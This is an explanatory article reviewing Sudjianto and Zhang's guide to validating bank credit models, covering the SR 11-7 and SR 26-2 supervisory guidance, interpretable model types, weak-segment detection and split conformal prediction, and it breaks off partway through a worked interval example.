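# Sudjianto and Zhang's structured approach to validating predictive models in banking

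## What does the paper cover, and which banking rules does it answer?

*Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024), by Agus Sudjianto and Aijun Zhang, is a practical guide to checking the statistical and machine-learning models that banks use to make predictions. It has three parts. Conceptual soundness concerns whether a model's data, inputs, design and assumptions suit its purpose. Outcome analysis compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes to find where the predictions fail. Ongoing monitoring continues the checks after the bank starts using the model.

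The division comes from US bank supervisors, who set it out in their April 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The guidance described broad expectations and let banks choose the methods, which Sudjianto and Zhang supply. They report no experiments of their own, so evidence for any particular test has to come from elsewhere. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2, and anyone using the paper now has to compare it with both.

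### Models, model risk and independent review

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns an estimate of something the bank does not yet know. With a personal loan, the unknown is whether the applicant will default, that is, fail to repay as agreed. A common tool for the job is logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs into a score z and converts the score into a probability:

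p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a bank uses its past loans to derive the formula z = −4 + 0.05 × (debt payments as a percentage of income) + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past year). An applicant who spends 20% of income on debt and has missed no payments scores −3, which gives a default probability of 4.7%. An applicant with the same debt payments and income but one missed payment scores −2.2, which gives a probability of about 10%. A bank that lends only to applicants with a default probability below 8% would approve the first and refuse the second. Banks make similar estimates to detect fraud, forecast losses or plan how much capital to hold.

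Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Sudjianto and Zhang take the idea from SR 11-7. Errors and misuse call for different checks. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans of $10,000 each, and its model predicts that 3% will default. If the bank loses 60% of the balance on each default, it should expect to lose $1.8 million. If the model is wrong and the true default rate is 5%, the loss is $3 million, and interest rates that covered the smaller loss may not cover the larger one. Misuse is harder to see. The model might work well for salaried employees until the bank applies it to self-employed borrowers, whose incomes swing from month to month. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would miss this problem because the arithmetic hasn't changed.

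The case for independent reviewers rests mostly on incentives. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the version of SR 11-7 that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later adopted, sets it out at length. Model users do challenge models, but they are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them". A sales team with lending targets has little reason to complain about a model that underestimates default, since the loans go through now and the losses arrive later. Developers know the model best, but they chose its inputs and have a stake in whether it passes review. The supervisors therefore wanted criticism from people with the incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed, which they called "effective challenge".

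The banking rules allowed developers and users to do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed the work critically and added its own checks. Sudjianto and Zhang quote this passage and argue that validation should ideally begin during development, when faults are easier to correct. They keep the condition of independent review but do not discuss how a bank protects that independence, for instance who the validators report to or who can stop a model from going into use.

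### Who wrote it

In 2024 Sudjianto worked at H2O.ai, a machine-learning software company, and at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Zhang worked at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, and a note in the paper separates the authors' views from the bank's. They present the paper as based on experience managing model risk since SR 11-7 came out. That experience qualifies them well to describe what validators do, but it is weaker support for claims that one technique works better than another.

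*Model Validation Practice in Banking* also has a commercial side, since H2O.ai has published it as a booklet on its website. For outcome analysis, Sudjianto and Zhang point readers to PiML, a toolbox they helped build, and at least five of the works they cite are their own. Much of what they recommend is standard statistics that other people invented, and they have little stake in it. But they also prefer inherently interpretable models, whose structure lets a person read off exactly how inputs produce a prediction. They have spent years developing such models, so outside evidence matters more for that recommendation.

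### From expectations to tests

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the 2011 guidance together. The FDIC adopted it in June 2017 with technical changes, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the OCC withdrew its copy. The FDIC did not expect the guidance to apply to institutions with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

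SR 11-7 covered any quantitative method that turned input data into quantitative estimates, including methods that relied partly on expert judgement. Validation had three core elements. For conceptual soundness, reviewers were to examine the evidence behind a model's design, data and variables, and to see how its outputs responded to changes in inputs. Ongoing monitoring included process verification (checking that data feeds, code and reports work as designed) and benchmarking (comparing the model with alternative data or models). Outcomes analysis included back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual results from a period not used to build the model. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or tightly restrict it, until they were resolved.

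The supervisors left validators to work out many of the details. For example, they wanted evidence that a model was "robust and stable" but did not specify how to disturb the inputs or measure the result. The table pairs their main expectations with the steps that Sudjianto and Zhang propose. A segment is a subgroup of cases whose results the validator examines separately. Data drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, and concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

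| Expectation in SR 11-7 | Step in the paper |
|---|---|
| Assess the quality and relevance of the data | Look for missing values, impossible entries, inconsistent formats and outliers |
| Justify the choice of variables | Filter and rank inputs; test whether each still matters once others are known |
| Examine key assumptions | State each assumption and compare it with the data |
| Compare the model with alternative approaches | Benchmark it against simpler and more complex models |
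| Check the effect of small changes in inputs | Add small amounts of noise and measure how far predictions move |
| Find situations where the model performs poorly | Break errors down by segment, such as loans with a high loan-to-value ratio |
| Account for uncertainty in the outputs | Put an interval around each prediction, using errors on held-back data |
| Compare forecasts with actual outcomes | Back-test the model and examine false positives and false negatives |
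| Test conditions outside the ordinary range | Simulate downturns and market shocks |
| Watch for changes in clients, products and markets | Measure data drift and test for concept drift |
| Run an adjusted model beside the original | Retrain on recent data and compare both models on the same test set |
| Review each model at least once a year | Test on a schedule, and revalidate after events such as a change in interest rates |
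| Verify data feeds, code and reports | Check and monitor the input data only |

The rows on poor performance and uncertainty draw on the supervisors' guidance on developing and using models. Sudjianto and Zhang add most to the 2011 text here, by making both central tasks for the validator. They add least on back-testing, which they define briefly as a comparison of predictions with historical data. The supervisors specified that observations should match the model's forecast horizon, so a model that forecasts default within a year needs a year of later outcomes before anyone can back-test it properly. Sudjianto and Zhang also omit the supervisors' warning that good results on a holdout sample, data set aside during development, are no substitute for back-testing.

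Sudjianto and Zhang also move benchmarking from ongoing monitoring to conceptual soundness, though SR 11-7 already allowed it during development as well. The supervisors treated a benchmark largely as a check on a model's outputs, so if a bank's default estimates differed from those of a vendor's model, someone had to find out why. Sudjianto and Zhang use it mainly to test whether a complex model, such as a neural network, outperforms a simple formula by enough to justify its complexity. A bank has reason to do both, and one that benchmarked only before launch would lose a useful source of later warnings.

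The paper gives little or no space to several subjects in SR 11-7. The most serious omission is process verification. For example, a software fault could send last month's default estimates to loan officers, leading to wrong decisions. Checks on data quality or model design would not reveal the fault, because the inputs would look normal and the model would be correct. The paper also does not cover overrides, where staff set aside a model's output. The supervisors wanted banks to track these because frequent overrides often mean that a model needs revision.

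Under SR 11-7, a bank had to validate its own use of a model it bought, even if the vendor kept the code secret, and it might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. A validator can still carry out some of the steps in the table without the code, such as feeding noisy inputs into the model or comparing its errors across segments, but can't retrain the model without the vendor's help. Sudjianto and Zhang do not sort their tests by whether they need the vendor's help, so a bank with many purchased models would have to do that itself.

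The paper also doesn't cover the firm-wide controls around individual models, so a bank could follow every step in it and still lack much of what the supervisors meant by model risk management. SR 11-7 called for a firm-wide inventory recording each model's purpose, restrictions and validation dates, partly so that a bank could see its aggregate risk. Models that share a faulty data source can fail together even if each has passed its own review. The 2011 text also assigned duties to the board, senior management and internal audit.

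Sudjianto and Zhang incorrectly say that SR 11-7 and similar guidance require banks to send regulators regular reports on validation findings. SR 11-7 contains no such requirement. Senior management was to report regularly to the board on significant model risk, and internal auditors were to report their findings to the board or its delegate. The guidance also listed supervisors among the people who benefit from good documentation. Other rules may demand more. The FDIC mentions in a footnote that certain capital rules contain explicit validation requirements for the banks they cover. Banks can check rules of that kind for what they must send to regulators.

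### What changed in April 2026

The same three agencies jointly issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. They expect it to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). It may also be relevant to smaller banks whose models are unusually prevalent or complex, or whose activities go beyond traditional community banking.

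Within a bank, the effort spent on each model now depends on its materiality. The agencies judge this by the model's exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output, and by its purpose. A default model for a large mortgage portfolio would rank high on both. For a model that the bank judges immaterial, it may be enough to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The agencies no longer expect a review at least once a year, and timing now varies with the model and its use. Sudjianto and Zhang had already advised banks to match the depth of validation to the risk, and to consider basic outcome analysis and periodic monitoring for low-risk models. They offered no method for rating the risk, whereas SR 26-2 at least names exposure and purpose as the factors to consider.

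The definition of a model is also narrower. It now covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In 2011 the supervisors had singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk.

The most striking change is that the agencies now state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner can no longer fault a bank merely for departing from it. In a footnote, the agencies keep the power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The change weakens one of Sudjianto and Zhang's reasons for thorough validation, which is that regulators expect it. The financial reason still holds, because a bank that underestimates defaults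 loses the same money under either version of the guidance. Obligations under other laws also remain, including a lender's duty to give applicants specific reasons when it refuses them credit.

SR 26-2 keeps the three-part structure. It lists the parts in the same order as the paper, with outcomes analysis before monitoring, and mentions benchmarking under conceptual soundness, where Sudjianto and Zhang had put it. The paper's outline therefore fits the current guidance slightly better than it fitted the old guidance. The agencies do not say where the arrangement came from.

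### Generative AI and the limits of scope

SR 26-2 does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or other content, or to agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. A commentary in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that bankers would have to sort out many of the concerns themselves. The OCC said in its April bulletin that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. The agencies appear not to have issued that request by early December 2026.

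On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, published a framework for its examiners and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) explains that the April principles cover models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is more applicable to generative or agentic ones. Its sixteen components, which range from permitted uses and human oversight to testing and cybersecurity, show banks what examiners may ask about. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), advised clients that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

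Sudjianto and Zhang's 2024 paper covers tests for predictive models and leaves fairness, safety and security to a separate paper. They maintained that the principles of validation extend to generative AI, but that the detailed tests would differ. A loan default forecast can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repaid, whereas a chatbot's answer to a question about mortgage terms can be right in many different wordings, or only partly right.

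A month later, Sudjianto, Zhang and three colleagues took up that problem in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024), which concentrates on systems that retrieve passages from a fixed collection of documents and write answers from them. Their procedure groups the documents by topic, samples from every group and uses a language model to write test questions about the samples. Software then scores the answers. For example, to check whether the documents support an answer, it converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the closest sentence in the retrieved text and averages the similarities. Because an answer can be close in meaning to the source and still be wrong, the researchers also use models that estimate whether the source text entails the answer. They then calibrate the scores against human ratings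 of a sample of answers, using a statistical model to convert each score into the probability that a person would approve the answer. They use a second rated sample to measure how reliable that probability is, and doubtful cases can go to a human reviewer. They acknowledge that poor topic groupings could leave parts of the collection untested, and that a small or uniform set of human ratings would limit the calibration.

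## How does a validator judge whether a model is conceptually sound?

The validator starts with the data. Suppose the bank wants to add income and location to the personal-loan model from the previous section, which estimates the chance of default from debt payments and missed payments. If some applicants left income blank, Sudjianto and Zhang would let the bank delete their records, fill in a typical value or treat "missing" as a category of its own. Deletion is safe only if the gaps are random. If self-employed people skip the question more often, deleting the incomplete records leaves the bank with little data on them for building the model.

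Simple rules catch a negative credit score, or a branch that records income monthly when the others record it yearly. Outliers take more judgement. A common rule takes the range that covers the middle half of the data and flags any value above that range by more than 1.5 times its width. If the middle half of applicants earn between $40,000 and $80,000, the rule flags everyone above $140,000, and most of them will be real high earners. Sudjianto and Zhang therefore want someone to examine each flagged case in context before the bank caps or removes it. They also list methods that check several inputs together, which can catch a 19-year-old with a 20-year credit history even though neither number is odd alone.

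These checks do not cover applicants who are absent from the data. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has few repayment records for the kind of applicant it used to refuse.

### Designing and selecting inputs

Sudjianto and Zhang prefer inputs that are easy to interpret and that move the prediction in a consistent direction, such as the share of income that goes to debt. They also recommend embeddings, which convert raw data into new variables. An autoencoder, for instance, is a neural network that can compress hundreds of spending habits into a few numbers. The two recommendations conflict because a loan officer can explain a high debt share to an applicant, but telling the applicant that "component 3 was too low" would explain little.

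The validator can choose among candidate inputs by dropping weak predictors after a simple statistical screen, comparing models built on different combinations of inputs, or using a training method that penalises large weights. Sudjianto and Zhang give LASSO and ridge regression as examples of the last method, as if both selected inputs. LASSO can remove an input by setting its weight to exactly zero, but ridge regression normally shrinks the weights and keeps every input.

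More ambitiously, Sudjianto and Zhang also propose using conditional independence tests to find causal features. Two variables are conditionally independent if, among cases that match on other variables, knowing one of the two doesn't help predict the other. In their example, location may correlate with default but no longer help predict it once the bank accounts for income and credit history.

In an invented example, 80% of borrowers in Northside have low incomes, compared with 20% in Southside. In both districts, 10% of low-income borrowers and 2% of high-income borrowers default. The overall default rate is 8.4% in Northside and 3.6% in Southside only because the districts have different mixes of incomes. The test shows that location is independent of default given income, so the bank can drop location from the model.

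Now suppose that job security matters too, and the bank doesn't record it. People with insecure jobs tend to rent in Northside, where landlords ask for fewer guarantees. They default at a rate of 12%, against 2% for people with secure jobs. Among borrowers with the same income, half of those in Northside have insecure jobs, compared with a tenth in Southside. The default rates are then 7% in Northside and 3% in Southside, and adding more loans to the data will not close the gap. The test marks location as probably causal, although moving a borrower from Northside to Southside would not change that person's risk.

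The test can also discard a real cause. If low income leads to default only through missed payments, income looks irrelevant once the test accounts for missed payments. Sudjianto and Zhang write that features which remain dependent are "more likely" to be causal, but a few lines later they claim that the method ensures a direct impact on the outcome. The second claim requires, among other things, that the bank has measured everything in borrowers' lives that affects both a feature and default, which is hardly plausible.

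The aim itself is reasonable. Causal features tend to stay predictive when the population changes, and a survey, *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), covers methods that use this tendency. Some search for inputs whose relation to the outcome holds across several populations. A bank could do something similar by fitting its model separately to different regions or lending years and questioning any input whose effect shifts. An effect can stay the same in all the available data and still not be causal, but this check at least addresses what the bank cares about.

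### Benchmarking against other models

The validator also checks whether the model needs to be as complicated as it is. Sudjianto and Zhang want it compared with both a simpler model and a more complex one. The second comparison shows what the bank gives up by staying simple. They set no threshold for a worthwhile gain, but a bank could judge the gain by converting it into money. Suppose a simple and a complex model each approve 9,000 of the same 10,000 applicants, and 270 of the simple model's borrowers default, compared with 250 of the complex model's. At a loss of $6,000 per default, the complex model saves $120,000, which the bank can weigh against the cost of validating and explaining it.

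### The duty to give reasons

Lenders need to explain their models' decisions partly for legal reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Sudjianto and Zhang cite *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, applied that duty to complex algorithms. The agency said a lender cannot excuse a failure to give reasons by saying its model is too opaque to understand.

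The circular also sets out the detailed requirements of Regulation B, which implements the Act. The reasons a lender gives an applicant must be the main factors it actually scored. It cannot just say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" or tick the nearest item on a standard form. However, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The law therefore requires a bank to identify the principal reasons correctly, by any method, but does not require a fully readable model.

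The circular was in force when Sudjianto and Zhang cited it in October 2024, but the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists it as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, the agency gave general reasons, chiefly that it now wants to issue guidance only where that guidance is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, and raised no specific objection to this circular. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", but it will not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

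The duty still applies because Congress wrote it into the Act and the circular only interpreted it. Lenders who ignore it still risk private lawsuits. Regulation B is now in dispute too. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced an October lawsuit against the CFPB for eliminating or narrowing three of the regulation's protections, so banks should check its current wording. Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan.

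### Why Sudjianto and Zhang distrust post-hoc explanations

Banks that use neural networks or large collections of decision trees often rely on post-hoc explanations, which are approximate accounts that a separate method produces after training. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP divides the gap between the applicant's prediction and an average prediction among the inputs, based on how much each input changes the prediction when it is added to different combinations of the other inputs.

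Sudjianto and Zhang object that an approximation may not describe the model accurately, which matters most when a decision affects someone's finances. Suppose a model raises its risk estimate sharply once debt payments pass 40% of income, but the estimate doesn't vary with debt payments above or below that threshold. For an applicant at 45%, LIME may sample cases on both sides of the threshold and show risk rising steadily with debt. The applicant might conclude that cutting payments to 42% of income would lower the estimated risk, but the estimate would stay the same.

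"Debt payments too high" would still be a correct reason for refusal, though. An approximation fails the legal test only when it names the wrong factors, and it is hard for the bank to know when that has happened. In a note to its circular, the CFPB did not forbid post-hoc methods, but it expected lenders to validate their accuracy and warned that this might be impossible with less interpretable models.

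### Models that are linear within each region

Sudjianto and Zhang would rather use models that need no separate explanation. One of their candidates is the ReLU network, a neural network built from units that compute max(0, x), so that positive values pass through and negative values become zero. Here is a tiny invented one for the loan model, where d is debt payments as a percentage of income and m is the number of missed payments:

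z = −3 + 0.05 × max(0, d − 20) + 0.10 × max(0, d − 40) + 0.8m

For an applicant with d between 20 and 40, only the first max term is active, and the formula simplifies to z = −4 + 0.05d + 0.8m, which is the logistic regression from the previous section. Above 40, both terms are active, and the formula becomes z = −8 + 0.15d + 0.8m. In each range, the formula gives exactly the z that the network computes.

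Boosted linear trees also give each applicant one exact linear formula. Each tree sorts applicants into groups and applies a linear formula to each group, and the model adds up the results from all its trees. The total is linear because a sum of linear formulas is always linear. For example, if one tree gives an applicant −3 + 0.04d and another gives −1 + 0.01d, the total is −4 + 0.05d.

The drawback is the number of formulas. A network with a hundred units can in principle divide applicants into far more regions than the bank has customers. Nobody can read all the formulas, and two nearly identical applicants may get different ones because they fall on either side of a boundary. Sudjianto and Zhang therefore call these models locally interpretable. A validator can check any single decision exactly but needs other tests to learn how the model behaves overall.

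### Functional ANOVA models

For a model that a person can read as a whole, they turn to functional ANOVA, which builds the prediction from separate effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs:

f(x) = g0 + Σ gj(xj) + Σ gjl(xj, xl)

The term g0 is the overall average, each gj is the main effect of one input, and each gjl is an interaction, the extra effect of two inputs together. The second sum counts each pair once. Sudjianto and Zhang misprint the main effect as g0(xj) in the formula, but write it correctly in the text below. Because each effect depends on only one or two inputs, the bank can plot and inspect every effect.

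The table works out the score of one applicant, with invented numbers.

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average, g0 | | −3.0 |
| Debt payments | 45% of income | +0.7 |
| Missed payments | 1 | +0.6 |
| Income | $38,000 | +0.1 |
| Debt and missed payments together | 45% and 1 | +0.3 |
| **Score** | | **−1.3** |

A score of −1.3 converts to a default probability of about 21%, well above the 8% limit used earlier, so the bank refuses the loan. The arithmetic is exact, but which reason comes first depends on how the bank divides the interaction between debt and missed payments. If it splits the interaction equally, debt contributes 0.85 and missed payments 0.75. If it assigns the whole interaction to missed payments, they contribute 0.9 and debt 0.7. The bank has to choose a rule for this and apply it consistently.

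Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* that when two inputs are strongly correlated, the data cannot show clearly whether they interact or whether each has a curved effect of its own. A person can then read the fitted model correctly and still misunderstand what drives default.

The same researchers, who include Sudjianto and Zhang, compared three functional ANOVA algorithms with XGBoost, a widely used method that adds together many decision trees. EBM builds each effect from small trees, GAMI-Net uses small neural networks, and GAMI-Lin-T, the group's new method, uses trees with linear formulas inside them. The researchers generated data from four known formulas, each with ten inputs that mattered and twenty that did not. They varied the correlation between inputs and the sample size, and averaged the results over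 ten random splits of the data. The table shows the mean squared error in three of the sixteen settings. Lower is better, but because of random noise, no model could average an error below about 0.25.

| Simulated data | XGBoost | GAMI-Lin-T | GAMI-Net | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairwise interactions, correlated inputs, 50,000 cases | 0.658 | 0.318 | 0.290 | 0.891 |
| Wave-shaped interactions, correlated inputs, 500,000 cases | 0.328 | 0.271 | 0.445 | 0.461 |
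| Some three-way interactions, uncorrelated inputs, 500,000 cases | 0.337 | 0.559 | 0.553 | 0.570 |

In the wave-shaped case, GAMI-Net and EBM did badly because their shared screening step missed two real interactions. XGBoost performed best in the last row because the other models cannot represent interactions among three inputs. Three of the four formulas contained no interactions among more than two inputs, which suited the functional ANOVA models.

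A test on real data is more informative for a bank. Hu and colleagues used one million mortgage records with more than 50 inputs to predict which loans would run into trouble, such as bankruptcy or payments at least 180 days late. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen troubled loan as riskier than a randomly chosen sound one. XGBoost scored 0.861, GAMI-Lin-T 0.856, EBM 0.853 and GAMI-Net 0.850, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across the splits. In this portfolio, the three readable models therefore scored about one point of AUC or less below XGBoost. This supports trying a readable model first, though the researchers all came from one bank and were partly testing their own methods, and the results reflect the software of 2023.

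The interpretable models gave partly different results for the mortgage data. The interaction between unemployment and credit score was among the top four interactions in GAMI-Lin-T, but EBM's screening step did not select it.

### Whether the explanation survives new data

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, studied this kind of disagreement on a large scale. They trained common models on 100 random samples of each dataset, each containing 70% of the cases, and compared the resulting lists of the most important features. Their main measure, average overlap, runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists, and gives more weight to the features ranked highest. The lists often changed a lot even when predictions did not, and more accurate models did not have more stable lists. For one simple method, a form of logistic regression,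 average overlap was 0.806 on a tumour dataset and 0.224 on a DNA dataset.

These findings partly support Sudjianto and Zhang, because SHAP-type methods and explanations of neural networks were the least consistent on average. But simple models were not always the most stable. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best overall, with both its built-in ranking and a post-hoc one.

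Gan and colleagues' study covers few of the models that Sudjianto and Zhang favour. It includes linear models and single decision trees, which Sudjianto and Zhang regard as readable, but leaves out boosted linear trees, EBM and GAMI-Net. It also includes a ReLU network, but Gan and colleagues explained it with post-hoc methods and did not extract its exact local formulas. None of the datasets concerns lending. An unstable ranking would undermine a broad claim, such as that missed payments matter more than income among the bank's borrowers, but it would not make a refusal notice false, because the notice describes the model the bank used.

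### Replication and random seeds

Sudjianto and Zhang ask for replication, mainly of a model's performance. The validator rebuilds the model on resampled data, for example by bootstrapping (drawing loans at random from the original set, with repeats allowed). The validator also changes the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine how software splits the data and where training begins. Large swings in performance suggest that the original result was partly due to luck.

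Many models will pass a test of predictive performance. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), researchers trained 100 XGBoost models on credit-card defaults, using different random seeds. The KS statistic, which measures how well a model separates defaulters from other customers, stayed between 41.31% and 43.63%.

Equally accurate models can give the same person meaningfully different predictions, a problem that *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) calls predictive multiplicity. Two versions of the loan model might each approve 9,000 of 10,000 applicants and still disagree about several hundred of them, which a validator who compares only overall accuracy would miss.

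Changing seeds alone is also a weak way to find such cases. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), researchers trained 10,000 decision trees on one simulated sample of 8,000 cases, varying the seed and other settings. The trees behaved similarly, even for cases where the two outcomes overlapped. Drawing new training data for each tree revealed far more of the conflicts. Bootstrapping therefore reveals more than changing seeds, provided the validator records how often each applicant's decision changes.

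The severity of this problem varies. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed about individuals much more often than worst-case theory suggests. Where models still disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score any of them produces. A bank that copied this rule would underestimate its losses unless it recalibrated the scores, so it might prefer to send applications on which its models disagree to a loan officer.

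## How does the workflow find weak segments, uncertain predictions and sensitivity to noise?

Sudjianto and Zhang advise validators to look for weak segments, measure uncertainty and test how predictions respond to noise, but they give few formulas or settings. Much of the missing detail is in PiML, their free Python toolbox. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that several financial institutions have adopted the toolbox since its launch in May 2022. PiML trains interpretable models like those in the previous section and runs diagnostic tests on any model that predicts a number or a yes-or-no outcome.

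A bank that buys a model from a vendor can search for weak segments using only a file of inputs, predictions and outcomes. It also has to run the model to test sensitivity to noise, and it needs the vendor's training data to test for overfitting.

### Weakness detection

The validator picks one or two inputs, such as the loan-to-value ratio, divides the data into segments by their values and measures the model's performance in each. PiML's *WeakSpot* page describes two ways to form the segments. Histogram slicing divides an input's range into bins of equal width, ten by default. Tree slicing records the model's error on each case and fits a small decision tree to find ranges where the errors are large. Tree slicing can place boundaries more usefully, but it works only for measures that average over individual cases, such as accuracy, and not for AUC, which compares pairs of cases.

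A segment counts as weak if its performance is below a threshold and it contains enough cases. In the guide's example, a model of Taiwanese credit-card customers gets about 82% of test cases right. With a threshold ratio of 1.1, the accuracy threshold is 0.82 / 1.1, or about 75%. The example sets the minimum size at 100 cases, whereas the default is 20. Slicing by one repayment variable reveals one weak region, and adding a second variable reveals five. The example searches the test data. By default, PiML searches the training data, which misses weaknesses that appear only on new cases.

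Accuracy is also a poor measure when defaults are rare. Suppose 3% of borrowers default and a model predicts that everyone will repay. The model is right 97% of the time, so the threshold is 0.97 / 1.1, or about 88%. In a segment where 10% default, the model is still 90% accurate, so the segment passes even though the model missed every default in it. Comparing actual with expected defaults would reveal this. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers in the segment a 3% chance of default, the expected number of defaults is 30, but the actual number is 100.

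### Weak segments that arise by chance

Measured accuracy varies by chance in small segments, so even a model that is equally accurate everywhere will seem to have weak ones. Suppose a model is right 82% of the time in every segment, and the validator uses each of 20 inputs to split 1,000 test cases into ten segments of 100. Each segment has about a 3% chance of falling below the 75% threshold, so about six of the 200 will look weak. For a segment of 20 cases, the chance is about 14%.

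PiML's *Segmented Diagnose (Classification)* example, which uses simulated credit data, shows how a ranked list can mislead. The model is about 68% accurate across all 4,000 test cases. The table compares three of its weakest segments. The last column divides each segment's shortfall by the standard error, the typical chance variation for a group of that size.

| Segment (scaled values) | Test cases | Accuracy | Standard errors below average |
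|---|---|---|---|
| Balance from 0.183 to 0.209 | 63 | 54.0% | 2.4 |
| Mortgage from 0.045 to 0.064 | 487 | 59.8% | 3.9 |
| Balance below 0.011 | 575 | 60.3% | 4.0 |

The software lists the first segment at the top because its accuracy is lowest, but the evidence that the other two are weak is much stronger. A shortfall like the first one would arise by chance in about one in 100 segments of that size, and the software searched dozens. Accuracy in the neighbouring ranges of balance is 72% and 80%, both above average, and a real weakness would seldom start and end so abruptly. The model also scored 75.6% on the training cases in this segment, 22 percentage points higher than on the test cases. The model may have overfitted there, but 63 cases are too few to tell.

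Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, point out that eight tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Their tool, Slice Finder, therefore flags a segment only if the difference between the model's performance there and on the rest of the data is both statistically significant and large relative to the spread of individual errors. It also adjusts for the number of segments it tests.

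A stricter safeguard is to search for weak segments in one part of the data and test them on another, as Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) do in *SubROC*. For each weak segment, they draw 1,000 random groups from the second part, with the same size and share of positive cases as the segment. If 10 of the 1,000 groups perform at least as badly as the segment, the p-value is 0.01. They then correct for the number of segments tested. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), which concerns medical risk models, adds the simple check of repeating the analysis while excluding ever larger groups, starting with the smallest, to see which findings remain.

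PiML's documented procedure includes the threshold and the minimum size but no significance test, so the bank has to add one. The bank could also list the segments that worry it before looking at the results, which keeps the number of tests small. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest several candidates, including borrowers with credit scores below 500 or above 800. They also suggest clustering, in which software groups similar borrowers without predefined segments. Clusters can reveal unexpected problems, but Chung and colleagues warn that they are hard to describe. This makes it difficult for a bank to write lending rules for them.

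### Overfitting and underfitting by segment

Once a weakness looks real, the validator needs to know its cause. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training data, so it predicts those cases better than new ones. An underfitted model is too simple to predict well on either set. PiML's *Overfit* page therefore compares training and test errors within each segment. In its example, a model of bicycle rentals has, between 7 and 9 in the morning, a mean squared error of 0.0156 in training and 0.0171 in testing. The gap of 0.0015 exceeds the example's threshold of about 0.0004.

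These thresholds are conventions. ValidMind, another validation tool, uses a fixed gap of 0.04 by default. PiML uses a ratio, but its guide defines it both as test performance relative to training performance and as a segment's gap relative to the average gap. A bank should find out which definition the software applies before reporting the result.

Sudjianto and Zhang treat consistently high error in a segment as a sign of underfitting and suggest adding interactions between inputs or building a separate model for the segment. But error can also be high because the outcome is hard to predict. If borrowers in a segment default mainly because of sudden illness, no combination of income and credit history will predict their defaults well. Extra complexity is unlikely to help if the complex benchmark model from the conceptual review also does badly in the segment.

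### Reliability and split conformal prediction

Reliability, in the paper's sense, concerns how uncertain each prediction is and whether the model measures that uncertainty correctly. The main method that Sudjianto and Zhang recommend is split conformal prediction, which puts an interval around the prediction of any model. They list its steps but omit the rule that sets the width of the interval. The full procedure for a numerical outcome is as follows:

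1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set, and fit the model on the training set only.
2. Predict each of the n calibration cases and calculate the absolute residual, which is the size of the error regardless of its sign.
3. Sort the absolute residuals from smallest to largest.
4. For coverage of 1 − α, multiply (n + 1) by (1 − α), round up to a whole number k, and take the kth smallest residual, q.
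5. For a new case with prediction ŷ, report the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Suppose a bank predicts what percentage of the balance it will lose when a loan defaults. It has 19 calibration loans, with these absolute residuals in percentage points:

1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 18, 31

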